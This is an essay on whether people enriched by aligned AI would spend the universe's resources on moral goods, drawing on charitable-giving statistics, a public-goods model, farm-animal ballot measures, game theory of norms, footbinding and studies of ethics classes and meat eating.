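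Altruists might not need such limits if they could compete equally well. In *Spreading Happiness to the Stars Seems Little Harder than Just Spreading* (2012), the researcher Carl Shulman imagines two civilisations settling an empty universe. The Locusts care only about expanding, while the Eudaimonians want to create happy lives. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians can expand almost as fast and create the happy lives afterwards. Their probes need only carry extra instructions, which he guesses might slow them by one part in a trillion, leaving them a hundredth of a light-year behind after the Locusts had travelled ten billion light-years.

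Even that delay would eventually be decisive in an infinite universe, but the expansion of space leaves only a limited number of galaxies within reach. Error-correcting codes could also stop the probes' goals from changing as they copied themselves. A commenter, apparently Hanson, agreed that the strategy could work but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Another commenter pointed out that the Eudaimonians must also be able to defend what they settle. If defence takes a lot of resources, they may have to go on consuming resources like Locusts after the expansion ends.

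In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), the AI researcher Paul Christiano makes a similar argument about society in general. He thinks selection favours patience, not selfishness. Anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to survive and gather resources, whatever they eventually want to do with them. Suppose two groups of investors earn the same return, but the patient group spends three percentage points less of its wealth each year. If the patient group starts with 1% of their combined wealth, it will have half in about 153 years.

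Christiano says history hasn't looked like this because animals, including humans, rarely plan far ahead, and parents cannot reliably pass on their values. He expects machines or organisations that can do both to remove these obstacles. One commenter doubted that people could build such stable planners in time, or make them efficient enough to survive against less careful rivals. Christiano replied that a competitor unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run, unless it first won an irreversible victory, for example by killing everyone else.

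Crawford objects that fanatics can be patient too. In one of his simulations, people who care about the long term and share Christiano's values start at 1% of the population with a growth rate of 1.5, fanatics start at 0.2% with a rate of 1.8, and the rest, who have little interest in the distant future, have a rate of 1. Christiano's allies rise to just over 20% and then decline as the fanatics take over. Crawford chose these numbers for illustration and thinks it implausible that either of these groups would keep a constant lead. Still, patience alone is no reason to expect good values to win. Christiano's optimism also depends on his belief that most people's long-term values are fairly similar to his own.

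Dai replied more generally to Barnett that selection may leave the winners free to spend their resources as they like. In *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement*, Barnett predicts that people will send probes into space mainly for a return on their investment. This forecast concerns what the winners will want, and it could be right even if selection would have allowed them to want something else.

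The winners will have the freedom Dai describes only if the contest ends with their holdings secure, which probably requires the defensive advantage that Assadi considers uncertain. They must also not have come to value accumulation for its own sake. Christiano notes that organisations that value expansion for its own sake currently expand more easily than those that treat it as a means, so this could be a serious problem. If the winners do keep their other values, competition will determine who owns most of the universe's resources, but the owners will use those resources according to their own beliefs. A mistake about which minds can suffer might then do most of its harm after the competition ends.

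## What people would do with great wealth, separately and together

Barnett expects whoever controls most of the future's resources to use them mainly for themselves. What people do with money now is a partial test of that forecast.

### Barnett's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Aligned AI systems will do what their owners want.
2. Their work will multiply their owners' wealth.
3. People spend most of their wealth on themselves, their families and their friends.
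4. They will go on doing so when they are far richer.

Barnett concludes that people will use aligned AI mostly for private consumption. If everyone is rich, this may be no worse than a world where people spend on each other. The harm comes when consumption hurts someone who has no money and no vote. For example, AI systems that can suffer might turn out to be more productive or cheaper to train. Their owners would then have to choose between cheaper goods and the welfare of the AIs, and Barnett expects most to choose the goods, as most people now choose meat. Barnett thinks this is at least somewhat likely, but accepts that technology might remove the conflict. So the pessimistic conclusion also depends on people still having to give something up to avoid harming others.

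The second premise does not specify who the owners will be. The habits of ordinary households are the right evidence if AI enriches everyone, but if it enriches a few thousand people, the habits of those few thousand matter much more.

### What people give now

Barnett supported the third premise with a chart of American household spending in 2019, in which gifts and charity made up 3.1%. The share has since fallen slightly. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2026), the average household made "cash contributions" of $2,237 in 2025, or 2.7% of its total spending of $81,905.

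Even this overstates charity, because cash contributions also include things like child support, alimony and money for relatives. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The New Year and household spending* (2026) lists some of these contributions separately. In 2024 the average household gave $781 to religious organisations and $322 to other charities, together 1.4% of its spending. That total was 34% higher than in 2010, but consumer prices rose by about 44% over the same years, so households gave roughly 7% less in real terms.

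Surveys of this kind probably miss much of what the largest donors give. Individuals gave $394.2 billion in 2025, or about $2,860 per household, according to Giving USA's *charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026). Foundations, companies and bequests brought the total to $617.2 billion.

American giving has hardly changed as a share of the economy for decades. Nonprofit Quarterly (2017) put it between 1.7% and 2.2% of GDP over the previous fifty years, while real income per person more than doubled. Foundation Source, a company that serves private foundations, reports a high of 2.3% in 2021 and 2.0% for 2025. Giving by individuals fell from peaks of 2.4% of disposable income in 2000 and 2005 to 1.7% in 2025 (Uchida 2026, *Key takeaways from Giving USA on 2025 philanthropy trends*).

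This is good evidence for the fourth premise over the range of incomes Americans have had so far. A constant share of a growing income is a growing amount, so it does not show that wealth makes people more selfish. But most donations don't go where an impartial altruist would send them. Religious organisations received nearly a quarter of the total in 2025. Devex's *Could US charitable giving eclipse the government as a source of aid?* puts giving to international causes at 0.12% of national income.

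Giving looks larger if we also count what people pay for together. Nonprofit Quarterly recounts that in the mid-twentieth century, researchers at the National Bureau of Economic Research counted government spending on social welfare as "public philanthropy". By that definition, American giving was routinely above 10% of national output and reached 12% at the end of the 1950s. Much of this was not altruism, because taxpayers expect to draw pensions themselves. Still, counting only private donations leaves out the main way people pay to help strangers.

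### Whether the rich give more

The share of income people give away varies less with income than most people assume. EconoFact's *Are Rich People Really Less Generous?* (2020) describes a study of 10,665 American households, surveyed every other year from 2000 to 2016. Across income groups covering roughly 99% of the population, average giving ranged only from 1.44% to 2.01% of income.

The same study also followed households as their incomes changed. When a household's income rose about 17%, from $60,000 to $70,000, its giving rose about 26%. If giving kept rising at that rate, a household whose income grew a hundredfold would give away about 18% of its income instead of 1.8%. The published version, *Generosity Across the Income and Wealth Distributions* (Meer and Priday, 2021), likewise found that richer households were more likely to give and gave more.

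That is hard to reconcile with the share people give away having stayed flat for fifty years. Perhaps people become more generous when they get richer than those around them, but not when everyone gets richer at once. If so, AI that made everyone richer would leave that share about the same. Nobody has tested this on increases in wealth as large as those Barnett and Dai have in mind.

How generous the richest Americans appear depends on whether their giving is compared with their income or their wealth. Americans with incomes above $10 million gave about 8.6% of their income, though EconoFact warns that the tax data behind this figure are less detailed. In *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?*, Balkir, Saez and colleagues (2025) matched the 400 or so richest Americans to their tax records. In 2018–20 this group's yearly giving equalled 11% of its economic income, which includes profits kept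 inside the companies its members own, but only 0.6% of its wealth. A fortune that grows by 5% a year, less 0.6% for charity, still doubles in about 16 years.

The share of their wealth that donors give away is the more important figure for the long-run future, because it shows whether they are giving their resources away or accumulating them. So far they are accumulating them. Forbes found that the 400 richest Americans had given $319 billion over their lifetimes, or 4.6% of their current wealth, and that 40% of them had given less than 1%. Warren Buffett gave about a fifth of the total.

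Wealthy people have promised to give more than they have given so far. Signers of the Giving Pledge promise to give away at least half their wealth, during their lives or at death. Fortune (2025) reported that the 57 original American signers had become 166% richer since signing, after inflation. Patient donors may reasonably let a fortune grow before spending it, as Christiano expects them to, so this growth doesn't prove bad faith. But an observer can't yet tell patient donors apart from people who will never give.

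The seven founders of the AI company Anthropic have made one of the largest pledges. They say they will give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the IPO price in November 2026, according to Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. That is about a third of what the whole Forbes 400 has given so far. Sataua (2026) reported in October, in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, that the company's securities filing calls the pledge voluntary and revocable. Its value also rises and falls with the share price, as Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'*.

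If the founders keep their word, they will be a serious exception to the third premise, and an important one because their wealth came from AI. But they aren't typical, since two of them became friends while discussing which charities do the most good. The pledge is therefore weak evidence of what the average person would do with great wealth. It is better evidence of how much could depend on who ends up owning AI.

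Even generous donors may care mostly about people alive now. In later forum comments, Barnett argues that concern for humanity's distant future is weak by almost every measure. Birth rates are falling, political debate is nearly all about living people, and emissions keep rising despite decades of argument about the climate. Barnett also cites a survey in which people who were simply asked about human extinction did not judge it uniquely bad. The birth rate is poor evidence, since someone can want humanity to flourish without wanting more children. The survey is better evidence, but only of what people think before reflecting at length. Barnett replies that claims about what they would think afterwards are speculative.

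### Whether selfish wants run out

Dai thought that people might satisfy their selfish wants before their moral ones.

Economists represent wants with a utility function, a formula for how satisfied someone is with what they have. Suppose a person divides their money between themselves and a moral cause, and each dollar for the cause adds the same small amount of satisfaction, k, however many they have already given. This person should spend on themselves until the next dollar spent that way would add less than k, and give the rest to the cause.

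If their satisfaction from their own spending is √x, the next dollar adds 1/(2√x), and they stop at x = 1/(4k²). If it is ln x, the next dollar adds 1/x, and they stop at x = 1/k. If it is linear, so that the billionth dollar pleases them as much as the first, they never stop unless the cause is worth more to them per dollar. In the table, k is set so that the first two people both stop at $250,000.

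| Satisfaction from spending on oneself | Selfish spending stops at | The same, if the person cares 100 times less about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | $250,000 | $25 million |
| Square root | $250,000 | $2.5 billion |
| Linear, and worth more per dollar than the cause | Never | Never |

With either curved function, someone with a trillion dollars gives away more than 99% of it, even with the weaker concern. If people's wants follow either curve, Dai is right, and the selfishness Barnett observes today is mostly because people are still poor.

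But the same formula wrongly predicts how people give today. If a household earns $50,000 and gives away $1,000, the formula implies that it wants no more than $49,000 for itself. If its income doubled, it should give all of the extra $50,000 to the cause, raising its giving from 2% to 51% of its income. Americans' incomes have more than doubled, but the share they give away has stayed near 2%.

So over the range we can observe, extra spending on moral wants seems to lose value about as fast as extra spending on selfish ones. The utility function log(x) + 0.02 log(m), where m is spending on the cause, fits better. Someone with these preferences gives away about 2% at any level of wealth, roughly as Barnett predicts.

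Dai could answer that no society has been rich enough to test the idea. More money still buys Americans better housing and health care, and it may stop doing so long before people own galaxies. I find this plausible for food and shelter, but some selfish wants, such as a longer life or more copies of oneself, may have no limit. Once people have satisfied their limited wants, they will spend the rest of their wealth on the unlimited ones, so Dai's conclusion follows only if those unlimited wants are moral.

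The desire for status may also never be satisfied, because one person can gain status only at another's expense. But competition for status need not use up many resources. Suppose 90% of owners mostly want the best land on Earth, and 10% want to fill distant galaxies with happy lives. The first group will bid up the price of the land, so the second group can sell its land to the first and buy galaxies cheaply. Most physical resources would then serve moral ends even though most owners were selfish. This would no longer hold if people came to compete over who has the most galaxies.

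### Selfish people who pool their money

Even if Barnett is right that the wants that never run out are mostly selfish, people might still spend nearly everything on moral goods, provided they could agree to do it together, according to Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by Tom Davidson, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor.

In the model, people buy three things. "Basics" are food, shelter and personal luxuries, which quickly lose their appeal. "Self-sims" are things that only the buyer cares about, such as simulations of themselves, and the buyer never tires of them. "Consensium" is something everyone values a little without limit, perhaps new civilisations of flourishing people. Each person's satisfaction is

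u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

where x and y are the person's own spending on basics and self-sims, and g is the whole world's spending on consensium. A dollar of self-sims is worth five billion times as much to its owner as a dollar of consensium. The world has $100 trillion to spend.

A single owner of everything would spend the first $400 on basics. When x dollars have gone to basics, the next dollar adds 1/(2√x), which falls to 0.025 when x reaches 400. The owner then switches to self-sims and never has a reason to buy consensium.

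If the money is instead divided equally among ten billion people who decide separately, each gets $10,000. Each faces the same comparison and spends $400 on basics, $9,600 on self-sims, and still nothing on consensium.

Finally, suppose the ten billion people make a binding agreement that each will contribute whatever the others contribute. Giving up one dollar now produces ten billion dollars' worth of consensium, which adds 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to each person's satisfaction. That is twice what a dollar of self-sims adds, so nobody buys self-sims. Basics are worth buying only until 1/(2√x) = 0.05, so each person spends $100 on basics and the other $9,900 on consensium.

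| Who decides | Basics | Self-sims | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion owners, separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion owners, together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Each person's satisfaction is 20 + 240 = 260 when they decide separately and 10 + 495 = 505 when they decide together, so they all prefer the agreement, although none of them has become less selfish. An economist who had seen them only as separate buyers would have concluded that they cared only about themselves.

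### Why the content of shared values matters more

Suppose everyone in the model becomes more altruistic and cares ten times as much about consensium. A pooled dollar is then worth 0.5, so each person stops buying basics after spending $1 on them. Moral spending, which is the spending on consensium, rises by 1%, from $99 trillion to $99.99 trillion.

What people count as consensium makes a far bigger difference, because it determines what the $99 trillion buys. Forethought mentions groups that might coordinate on punishing wrongdoers excessively, or on leaving huge regions of space as nature preserves, which it regards as having no value. It would prefer that these groups spent the money on themselves. Less obviously, humans might pay for vast numbers of happy human-like minds when other kinds of mind could flourish far more on the same resources. Shared mistakes about consciousness or well-being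 would then direct almost all the spending, even though hardly anyone cared much about morality.

How much people care about consensium does matter below a certain point. If they cared 60% less than is assumed in the model, a pooled dollar would be worth 0.02, less than a dollar of self-sims, and they would buy no consensium. With the original numbers, the agreement is worth making only if at least five billion people take part. Forethought guesses that future people might plausibly value their private goods a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared ones, in which case far smaller groups would be enough.

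People may also prefer to pool their money with those most like them. A nationalist, for example, might value benefits to the nation a hundred times as much as consensium. To this person, an agreement with one billion compatriots is worth ten times as much as one with all ten billion people. If people end up with no moral wants in common, which some philosophers think likely, they have no reason to pool their money and can only trade.

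### Free riders and fixed shares

The agreement has to be binding because everyone has an incentive to break it. A person who keeps their $10,000 while the rest contribute gets both the self-sims and everyone else's consensium, which raises their satisfaction from 505 to 755. The simple arms race has the same structure.

Forethought was at first hopeful that voluntary contracts could solve this, particularly if advanced AI makes them cheap to write and enforce, but became sceptical. Suppose 1,000 people each value a dollar spent on consensium at 1% of a dollar spent on themselves, and a contract obliges every signer to pay $1 if at least 900 sign. If the contract takes effect, each person gets at least $9 worth of satisfaction for at most $1, but each would rather be one of the 100 whose signatures aren't needed. In the equilibrium Forethought calculates, the contract takes effect only about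 a third of the time.

Among 100 million people, the contract succeeds 99% of the time if they value consensium at 0.1% of private spending. If they value it at 0.001%, the contract succeeds only about once in 100,000 attempts, even though success would still give each person $900 worth of satisfaction for $1. Requiring everybody to sign removes the temptation to hold out, but it lets a single stubborn or confused person block the deal. People who can edit their own values might deliberately stop caring about consensium so that nobody asks them to pay. The paper concludes that government taxation, for all its faults, is currently the best method.

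They also describe a way around free riding that depends on a disputed theory of rational choice. Some philosophers think a person should treat their own decision as evidence about what similar minds elsewhere will decide. On this view, in a large enough universe, someone who buys consensium has reason to expect enormous numbers of others to buy it too, so even a dictator might buy it. A ruler's view of decision theory could therefore determine how they use a galaxy. Dai worries about this kind of dependence on philosophy.

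The most important exception is that people may spend a fixed share of their money on moral goods regardless of what it buys. If everyone in the model gives 2%, total spending on consensium is $2 trillion whether one person owns the world or ten billion do, and whether or not they coordinate. Lowering the price of moral goods doesn't change how much people spend on them. Spending is then proportional to how strongly people care, and Barnett's extrapolation holds.

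Forethought accepts that this matches how people usually behave today. People who learn that some charities achieve far more per dollar than others rarely shift money from their own spending to charity. But the flat 2% record is not conclusive, because other preferences can produce it too. Suppose someone's satisfaction is √x + 0.14√g, where x is what they spend on themselves and g is the total that everyone gives away. If this person owns all the wealth, they give away about 2% of it, however much there is. If a hundred such people split the same wealth and decide separately, they give only about 0.02%, since each relies on the others. If they can make a binding agreement to act together, they give about two-thirds.

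These preferences look the same as fixed shares if we only observe a sole owner getting richer. The difference shows when each dollar given starts to achieve more. The best evidence would therefore come from cases where the same people can act both alone and together.

The example also shows a risk in spreading wealth widely. If people can't coordinate, a hundred owners may spend less on moral goods than one owner would, because one owner has only one set of private wants to satisfy and so has more left over. For some preferences, this is true even if people can coordinate.

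### Eggs, meat and ballots

Farm animals are one of the few such cases, since people decide how to treat them both as shoppers and as voters. A shopper who buys cage-free eggs pays the extra cost and spares perhaps one hen, while a voter who supports a ban agrees to pay the same extra cost only if everyone else in the state does too. Suppose cage-free eggs cost someone an extra $30 a year, and sparing a hen is worth 10 cents to them. Buying the eggs is then a bad bargain, but a law that spares ten million hens is worth $1 million to them for the same $30.

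Concern for animals is hard to see in what Americans buy. The average household spent $1,579 on meat, poultry, fish and eggs to eat at home in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 11.7% more than the year before. Bird flu had pushed up the price of eggs, so households may not have eaten more. Spending across all households was about $218 billion. Americans gave $24.6 billion to environmental and animal charities combined in the same year, according to Giving USA.

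Americans behave differently at the polls. In November 2016, when fewer than one in five American hens lived outside cages, 78% of Massachusetts voters approved a ban on selling eggs from caged hens, along with pork and veal from tightly confined animals. California voters passed a similar law in 2018 with 63% of the vote. Both laws cover food produced in other states, so shoppers can't avoid the cost by buying imports.

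The gap between votes and purchases is roughly what the moral public goods model predicts, and it counts against the view that people's shopping reveals all they care about. It also helps with the puzzle of the two shoppers who buy the same chicken for different reasons. Someone who buys caged eggs but votes to ban them evidently doesn't believe hens feel nothing. They buy the eggs because they are cheaper and because acting alone is futile, and better moral philosophy would not change what they buy.

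There are other explanations for the gap between votes and sales. One ballot almost never decides an election, so a voter can express sympathy for hens with almost no chance that the vote will raise prices, and some may not have realised that prices would rise. Everyone's vote also counts equally, while people who spend more have more influence on sales. However, if people voted only to express sympathy, they should approve nearly any measure that sounds kind, and they don't.

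In September 2022, Swiss voters rejected an initiative to abolish factory farming. It would have raised standards for all farm animals, and for imports, to roughly those of organic farming over 25 years. Switzerland had banned battery cages three decades earlier, so the proposal went much further than the American laws did. Even so, 37% voted for it, while organic food made up only about 11% of Swiss food sales. In 2024, voters in Sonoma County, California, rejected, by about 85% to 15%, a measure to phase out large livestock farms, although California had banned the sale of eggs from caged hens six years earlier.

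Voting therefore seems to bring out a real but limited moral concern. People will accept somewhat higher egg prices, but they have not been willing to vote for anything that would make meat expensive or threaten local farms. In the model, coordination moves nearly all spending to the shared good once the threshold is passed. Actual voters have moved only a little of theirs, which looks more like preferences in which the desires for private and shared goods both weaken as they are satisfied.

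The American laws have nonetheless changed what farms do. About 4% of the country's hens were cage-free in 2010, and more than 40% were by 2025, partly because of state bans and partly because campaigners persuaded large food companies to pledge to switch. In May 2023, the Supreme Court upheld California's law against a challenge from pork producers. In July 2025, the federal government sued California over its egg rules, arguing that federal law on egg inspection overrides them.

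High prices still threaten such laws. Nevada suspended its cage-free requirement for 120 days in February 2025, when bird flu had made eggs scarce and expensive. People in a much richer society would hardly notice the extra cost of cage-free eggs, which supports Dai's view that wealth makes moral wants easier to satisfy. But the growth that makes welfare standards affordable has also let people eat more animals. World meat production per person has roughly doubled since the early 1960s.

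## Morality as a by-product of getting along

Barnett told Dai that much of what people call morality is a by-product of how they get along and has little to do with deep reflection. Votes to ban hen cages don't fit this account easily, since hens can't reciprocate. But most everyday morality concerns people who deal with each other repeatedly, and game theory explains a good deal of it.

### Hume, Binmore and reciprocity

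The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that rules about property and promises are conventions. He compared them to the common stroke that two men rowing a boat settle into without promising each other anything. In *The Origins of Fair Play* (Binmore 2007), the economist Ken Binmore quotes Hume's explanation of why people keep such rules. One man helps another "without bearing him any real kindness", because he expects help in return. The other returns the help because he foresees the consequences of refusing.

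Game theorists study this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the simple arms race. Two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0, so in a single meeting a player scores more by cheating.

Now suppose they expect to keep meeting, and each plans to cooperate until the other cheats and to cheat forever after that. Let δ be the value today of one unit of payoff at the next meeting. It is lower if people are impatient or might not meet again. Cooperating forever is worth

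3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

Cheating brings 5 today and 1 at every later meeting, which is worth

5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least ½.

Selfish people can therefore behave honestly for decades without any moral insight, provided they care enough about future dealings and can catch cheats. The longer a victim takes to notice cheating, the more people must care about the future. δ must be at least 0.71 if noticing takes two meetings, and at least 0.93 if it takes ten. Binmore's example is the Antwerp diamond market, where traders hand each other stones without written contracts because the market shuts out anyone suspected of misconduct.

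### Why reciprocity allows almost any norm

Several game theorists independently found a more general result in the early 1950s, now known as the folk theorem. It says that sufficiently patient players who can monitor each other can sustain any pattern of behaviour that gives everyone more than their minimax payoff on average. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on them when they respond as well as possible. In the example this is 1, because a person whose partner always cheats can cheat too.

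Many of these patterns are unfair. Suppose Adam and Eve follow a custom in which both cooperate on odd days, but on even days Adam cheats and Eve still cooperates. Adam averages 4 and Eve 1.5. Eve would prefer equal treatment, but if she rebels and Adam responds by cheating forever, she will average about 1. The custom is stable if both have a δ of about 0.85 or more. So a norm can be unfair even if it has lasted and the people it harms comply with it.

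The theory explains why societies have norms but not which ones they have. Binmore calls this the equilibrium selection problem. An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour, and most repeated games have many. Binmore argues that our foraging ancestors had no leaders to choose an equilibrium for them, and that a sense of fairness evolved as a way to choose one. He thinks it works roughly as if people asked what rule they would agree to without knowing which role they would have.

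Binmore traces this to food sharing, which insures everyone against hunger. Vampire bats share blood with unrelated roostmates who have helped them before, and the foraging societies that survived into the twentieth century shared meat fairly equally. He adds that if evolution had given us another way of sharing, we would think it just as well founded as the one we have.

Seabright, in *The evolution of fairness norms*, objects that Binmore assumes people are purely self-regarding. He argues that cooperation among such people requires very reliable monitoring, but if foragers could monitor each other that well, a sense of justice would have given them no advantage and would be hard to explain. *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice* adds the mathematical objection that, with several players, the folk theorem's equilibria are not dynamically stable, so small disturbances may lead people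 away from them. It argues that evolution gave humans real altruism and group loyalty. If so, people care about some others for those others' sake, but they didn't necessarily come to care through reasoning.

Binmore also limits his theory to small matters, such as who goes through a door first or whose turn it is to wash the dishes. He says our sense of fairness did not evolve to organise nation states. Applying his account to a civilisation spread across galaxies would be a large further step.

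He does not think reform is hopeless, either. People can discuss a better equilibrium and move to it, but talking may not be enough. Suppose two hunters, Adam and Eve, each get 4 if both hunt a stag and 2 if both chase hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 3. Adam gains if Eve hunts the stag, whatever he plans to do himself, so he has reason to promise to join her either way, and she learns nothing from his promise. Everyone can accept a correct argument that they would all be better off under another norm and still not change what they do.

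### Ploughs and survey answers

If many norms are stable, economic conditions may help determine which one a society has. *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn, 2013) tests a theory by the economist Ester Boserup about why some societies expect women to stay at home. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than hoeing and is harder to combine with childcare. Boserup thought that men therefore took over the farm work where people used ploughs, and that the belief that women's natural place is at home grew out of this division of labour.

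The economists started with records of 1,265 ethnic groups before industrialisation. On a five-point scale of women's share of farm work, groups with ploughs scored about 0.9 points lower than similar groups without them. The economists then estimated how many people in each modern country descend from plough users. Women's participation in the labour force averaged 51% in 2000. After they allowed for income and several historical differences, it was about 12 percentage points lower in a country where everyone descended from plough users than in one where nobody did.

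Alesina and colleagues checked whether societies that already kept women at home were quicker to adopt the plough. They used the fact that ploughs help more with wheat, barley and rye than with sorghum and millet. Soil and climate, not attitudes to women, determine which of these crops grow well. Societies on land suited to wheat, barley and rye were more likely to adopt the plough, and their descendants have less equal gender norms today. The children of immigrants with plough-using ancestors also hold less equal beliefs about gender than other people born in the same country, so present-day laws and job markets can't be the whole explanation.

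The plough and five other historical characteristics together account for only 22% of the variation in women's employment between countries. Nearly all Europeans descend from plough users, so plough use cannot explain why attitudes differ within Western Europe. The link between plough use and women's share of seats in parliament is fragile, because it is statistically significant only after allowing for national income.

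Even so, the study supports part of Barnett's view, because people seem to have adopted a moral belief that suited their way of producing food. But the belief survived after most of their descendants had left farming. If the belief that women belong at home is wrong, as most moral outlooks that value equal freedom imply, then an economic force created a lasting moral error.

Evidence on such beliefs often comes from the World Values Survey, which has collected data on people's values in many countries since 1981. One question is whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. Alesina and colleagues report that 3.6% of respondents in Iceland and 99.6% in Egypt agreed in the surveys of 1999 to 2004. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who led the project for many years, argued that people who grow up with economic security come to care more about self-expression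 and tolerance.

Survey comparisons are weak evidence that wealth makes countries more tolerant. Tolerant countries might grow richer because they let more people work and invent, or something else might cause both. Translated questions may not mean quite the same thing everywhere, and people may tell an interviewer what they think they ought to say. Near-unanimous agreement in Egypt could reflect real consensus, a strong sense of which answer is acceptable, or both.

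Attitudes can also change much faster than wealth. Figueroa and Fouka (2023) note in *Structural Transformation and Value Change* that the share of Americans who approved of sex between adults of the same sex rose from 20% to 60% between 1990 and 2020. They cite research linking changes in values to technology, wars and epidemics as well as to economic growth. The usual explanation is that such events change which actions benefit people, people change their behaviour, and their beliefs follow.

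### Two explanations for the end of footbinding

For nearly a thousand years, many Chinese families broke and bound their daughters' feet to keep them small. The custom then faded away in less than a century, according to Figueroa and Fouka. The practice is a good test because it was extremely painful and had survived many changes of government and belief.

The political scientist Gerry Mackie explains footbinding as a marriage convention. Parents bound their daughters' feet because men's families expected it, and no family could stop alone without harming its daughter's marriage prospects. He argues that the custom ended when reformers formed associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet, so members' daughters could still find husbands.

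Suppose, for illustration, that parents value a daughter's marriage at 10 and count her suffering from footbinding as a loss of 3. A girl with bound feet will certainly marry, so binding is worth 7. Leaving her feet natural is worth 10 times the share of families who accept such brides, so it is better only when that share exceeds 70%. In a district where 60% of families would accept natural feet, every family would still bind, even if all of them hated the custom. Families who promise to marry among themselves raise the share to 100% within their own group, so even a fairly small association could abandon binding.

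The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates give an economic explanation for foot-binding. From interviews with elderly village women, they conclude that it made young girls sit still and work with their hands, mainly at spinning and weaving, which many families relied on for income. When factories made cheap yarn and cloth, the girls' handwork lost its value, so parents no longer had a reason to bind their daughters' feet.

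A rapid collapse fits both explanations, because cheap factory goods can spread as quickly as a reform campaign. Places that had only the goods or only the campaign would be better evidence. If Gerry Mackie is right, footbinding should have persisted where factory cloth arrived but nobody organised an alternative marriage market. If Bossen and Gates are right, it should have ended in those places, and campaigners should have had little success where girls' spinning still paid.

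Factories and the associations may both have been necessary. If a girl's handwork adds 4 to the value of binding in the example, binding is worth 11 and leaving her feet alone is worth at most 10. Her parents would not join an association even if every member's son would marry her. Once handwork adds less than 3, joining becomes worthwhile, but a family acting alone may still do better by binding. In that case, factories would have made reform possible and the associations would have carried it out, so we couldn't give each a separate share of the credit.

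Moral argument has a modest role in this combined account. Reformers had to persuade some parents that foot-binding was harmful enough to organise against. But parents presumably knew that it hurt their daughters. The example requires only that they had found no better way to secure a marriage or an income, not that they were mistaken about the pain.

### Whether an ethics class changes what students eat

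In historical cases, the arguments people hear rarely change while prices stay the same. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports an experiment that changed the arguments but not the prices for 1,332 students in four philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. About half read a ten-page article against eating meat and discussed it for 50 minutes. The others did the same with an article arguing that people should give money to charity instead of buying luxuries. Each group could also watch a related video.

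Two of the researchers, Cokelet and Singer, expected students to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, because his earlier research had found that ethics professors behave no better than other professors.

The researchers obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be meals, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that studied meat and stayed at 52% in the other group. About a week after the class, 43% of the first group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the second.

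The effect seems to have lasted at least several weeks. It came from many students eating slightly less meat, and only one student clearly appeared to become vegetarian. Students' opinions were only weakly correlated with their purchases (−0.13), accounting for less than 2% of the variation in how much meat they bought.

Other results gave less support to the idea that moral argument works. The researchers gave students $10 restaurant vouchers, and in each group about 10% of those who redeemed them chose a meal without meat. Students who read the argument against luxuries were, if anything, less willing to give up luxuries than those who read about meat. The teaching assistants who taught the classes on meat were all vegetarians, so students might have responded to their example.

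A follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023), dealt with some of these problems by using teachers with various diets and showing a film with factory-farm footage in only about half the classes. It compared 113 students who took the classes with 226 who didn't.

| Group | Purchases containing meat, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No class | 31% | 30% |
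| Class without film | 30% | 25% |
| Class with film | 30% | 21% |

The teacher's diet made no detectable difference to what students bought. The film didn't change their opinions any more than the reading and discussion did, but it may have had more effect on their purchases. Without the film, the fall was only just statistically significant, and it wasn't significant for purchases of at least $4.99. So the class changed behaviour, but it is less certain that argument alone did.

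Similar experiments elsewhere have also found small effects. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a study by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante, who gave some economics students at Occidental College a talk about meat, health and the climate. Meat fell from about 58% to 54% of their purchases, then rose back towards its old level by the end of the year. A later analysis, covering more than 100,000 meals over three years, found a reduction of 5.6 percentage points with no sign of reversal. *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities*, by Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues, found that videos reduced meat choices in trials of 39 and 102 students, but the trials measured only single meals.

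The average effect is smaller still. *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, a summary from the Humane and Sustainable Food Lab, combined 41 randomised studies that measured what people ate at least a day after the intervention began. The average reduction was 0.07 standard deviations, or about 3.5 percentage points for a choice that people make half the time. Adding 22 less rigorous studies raised the estimate to 0.2, which suggests that weaker methods exaggerate the effect. Some of these studies did not use moral arguments, but instead made vegetarian dishes more prominent or told diners that the dishes were popular.

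Cutting meat purchases by an eighth is an impressive result for an hour of teaching, but it is small compared with the long rise in world meat production per person. These experiments also measure only individuals' own purchases, so they miss any effect an argument might have by changing the law. A member of the Food Lab suggested in the comments that donors might do better to fund work on ballot measures, because people often vote to ban practices whose products they buy.

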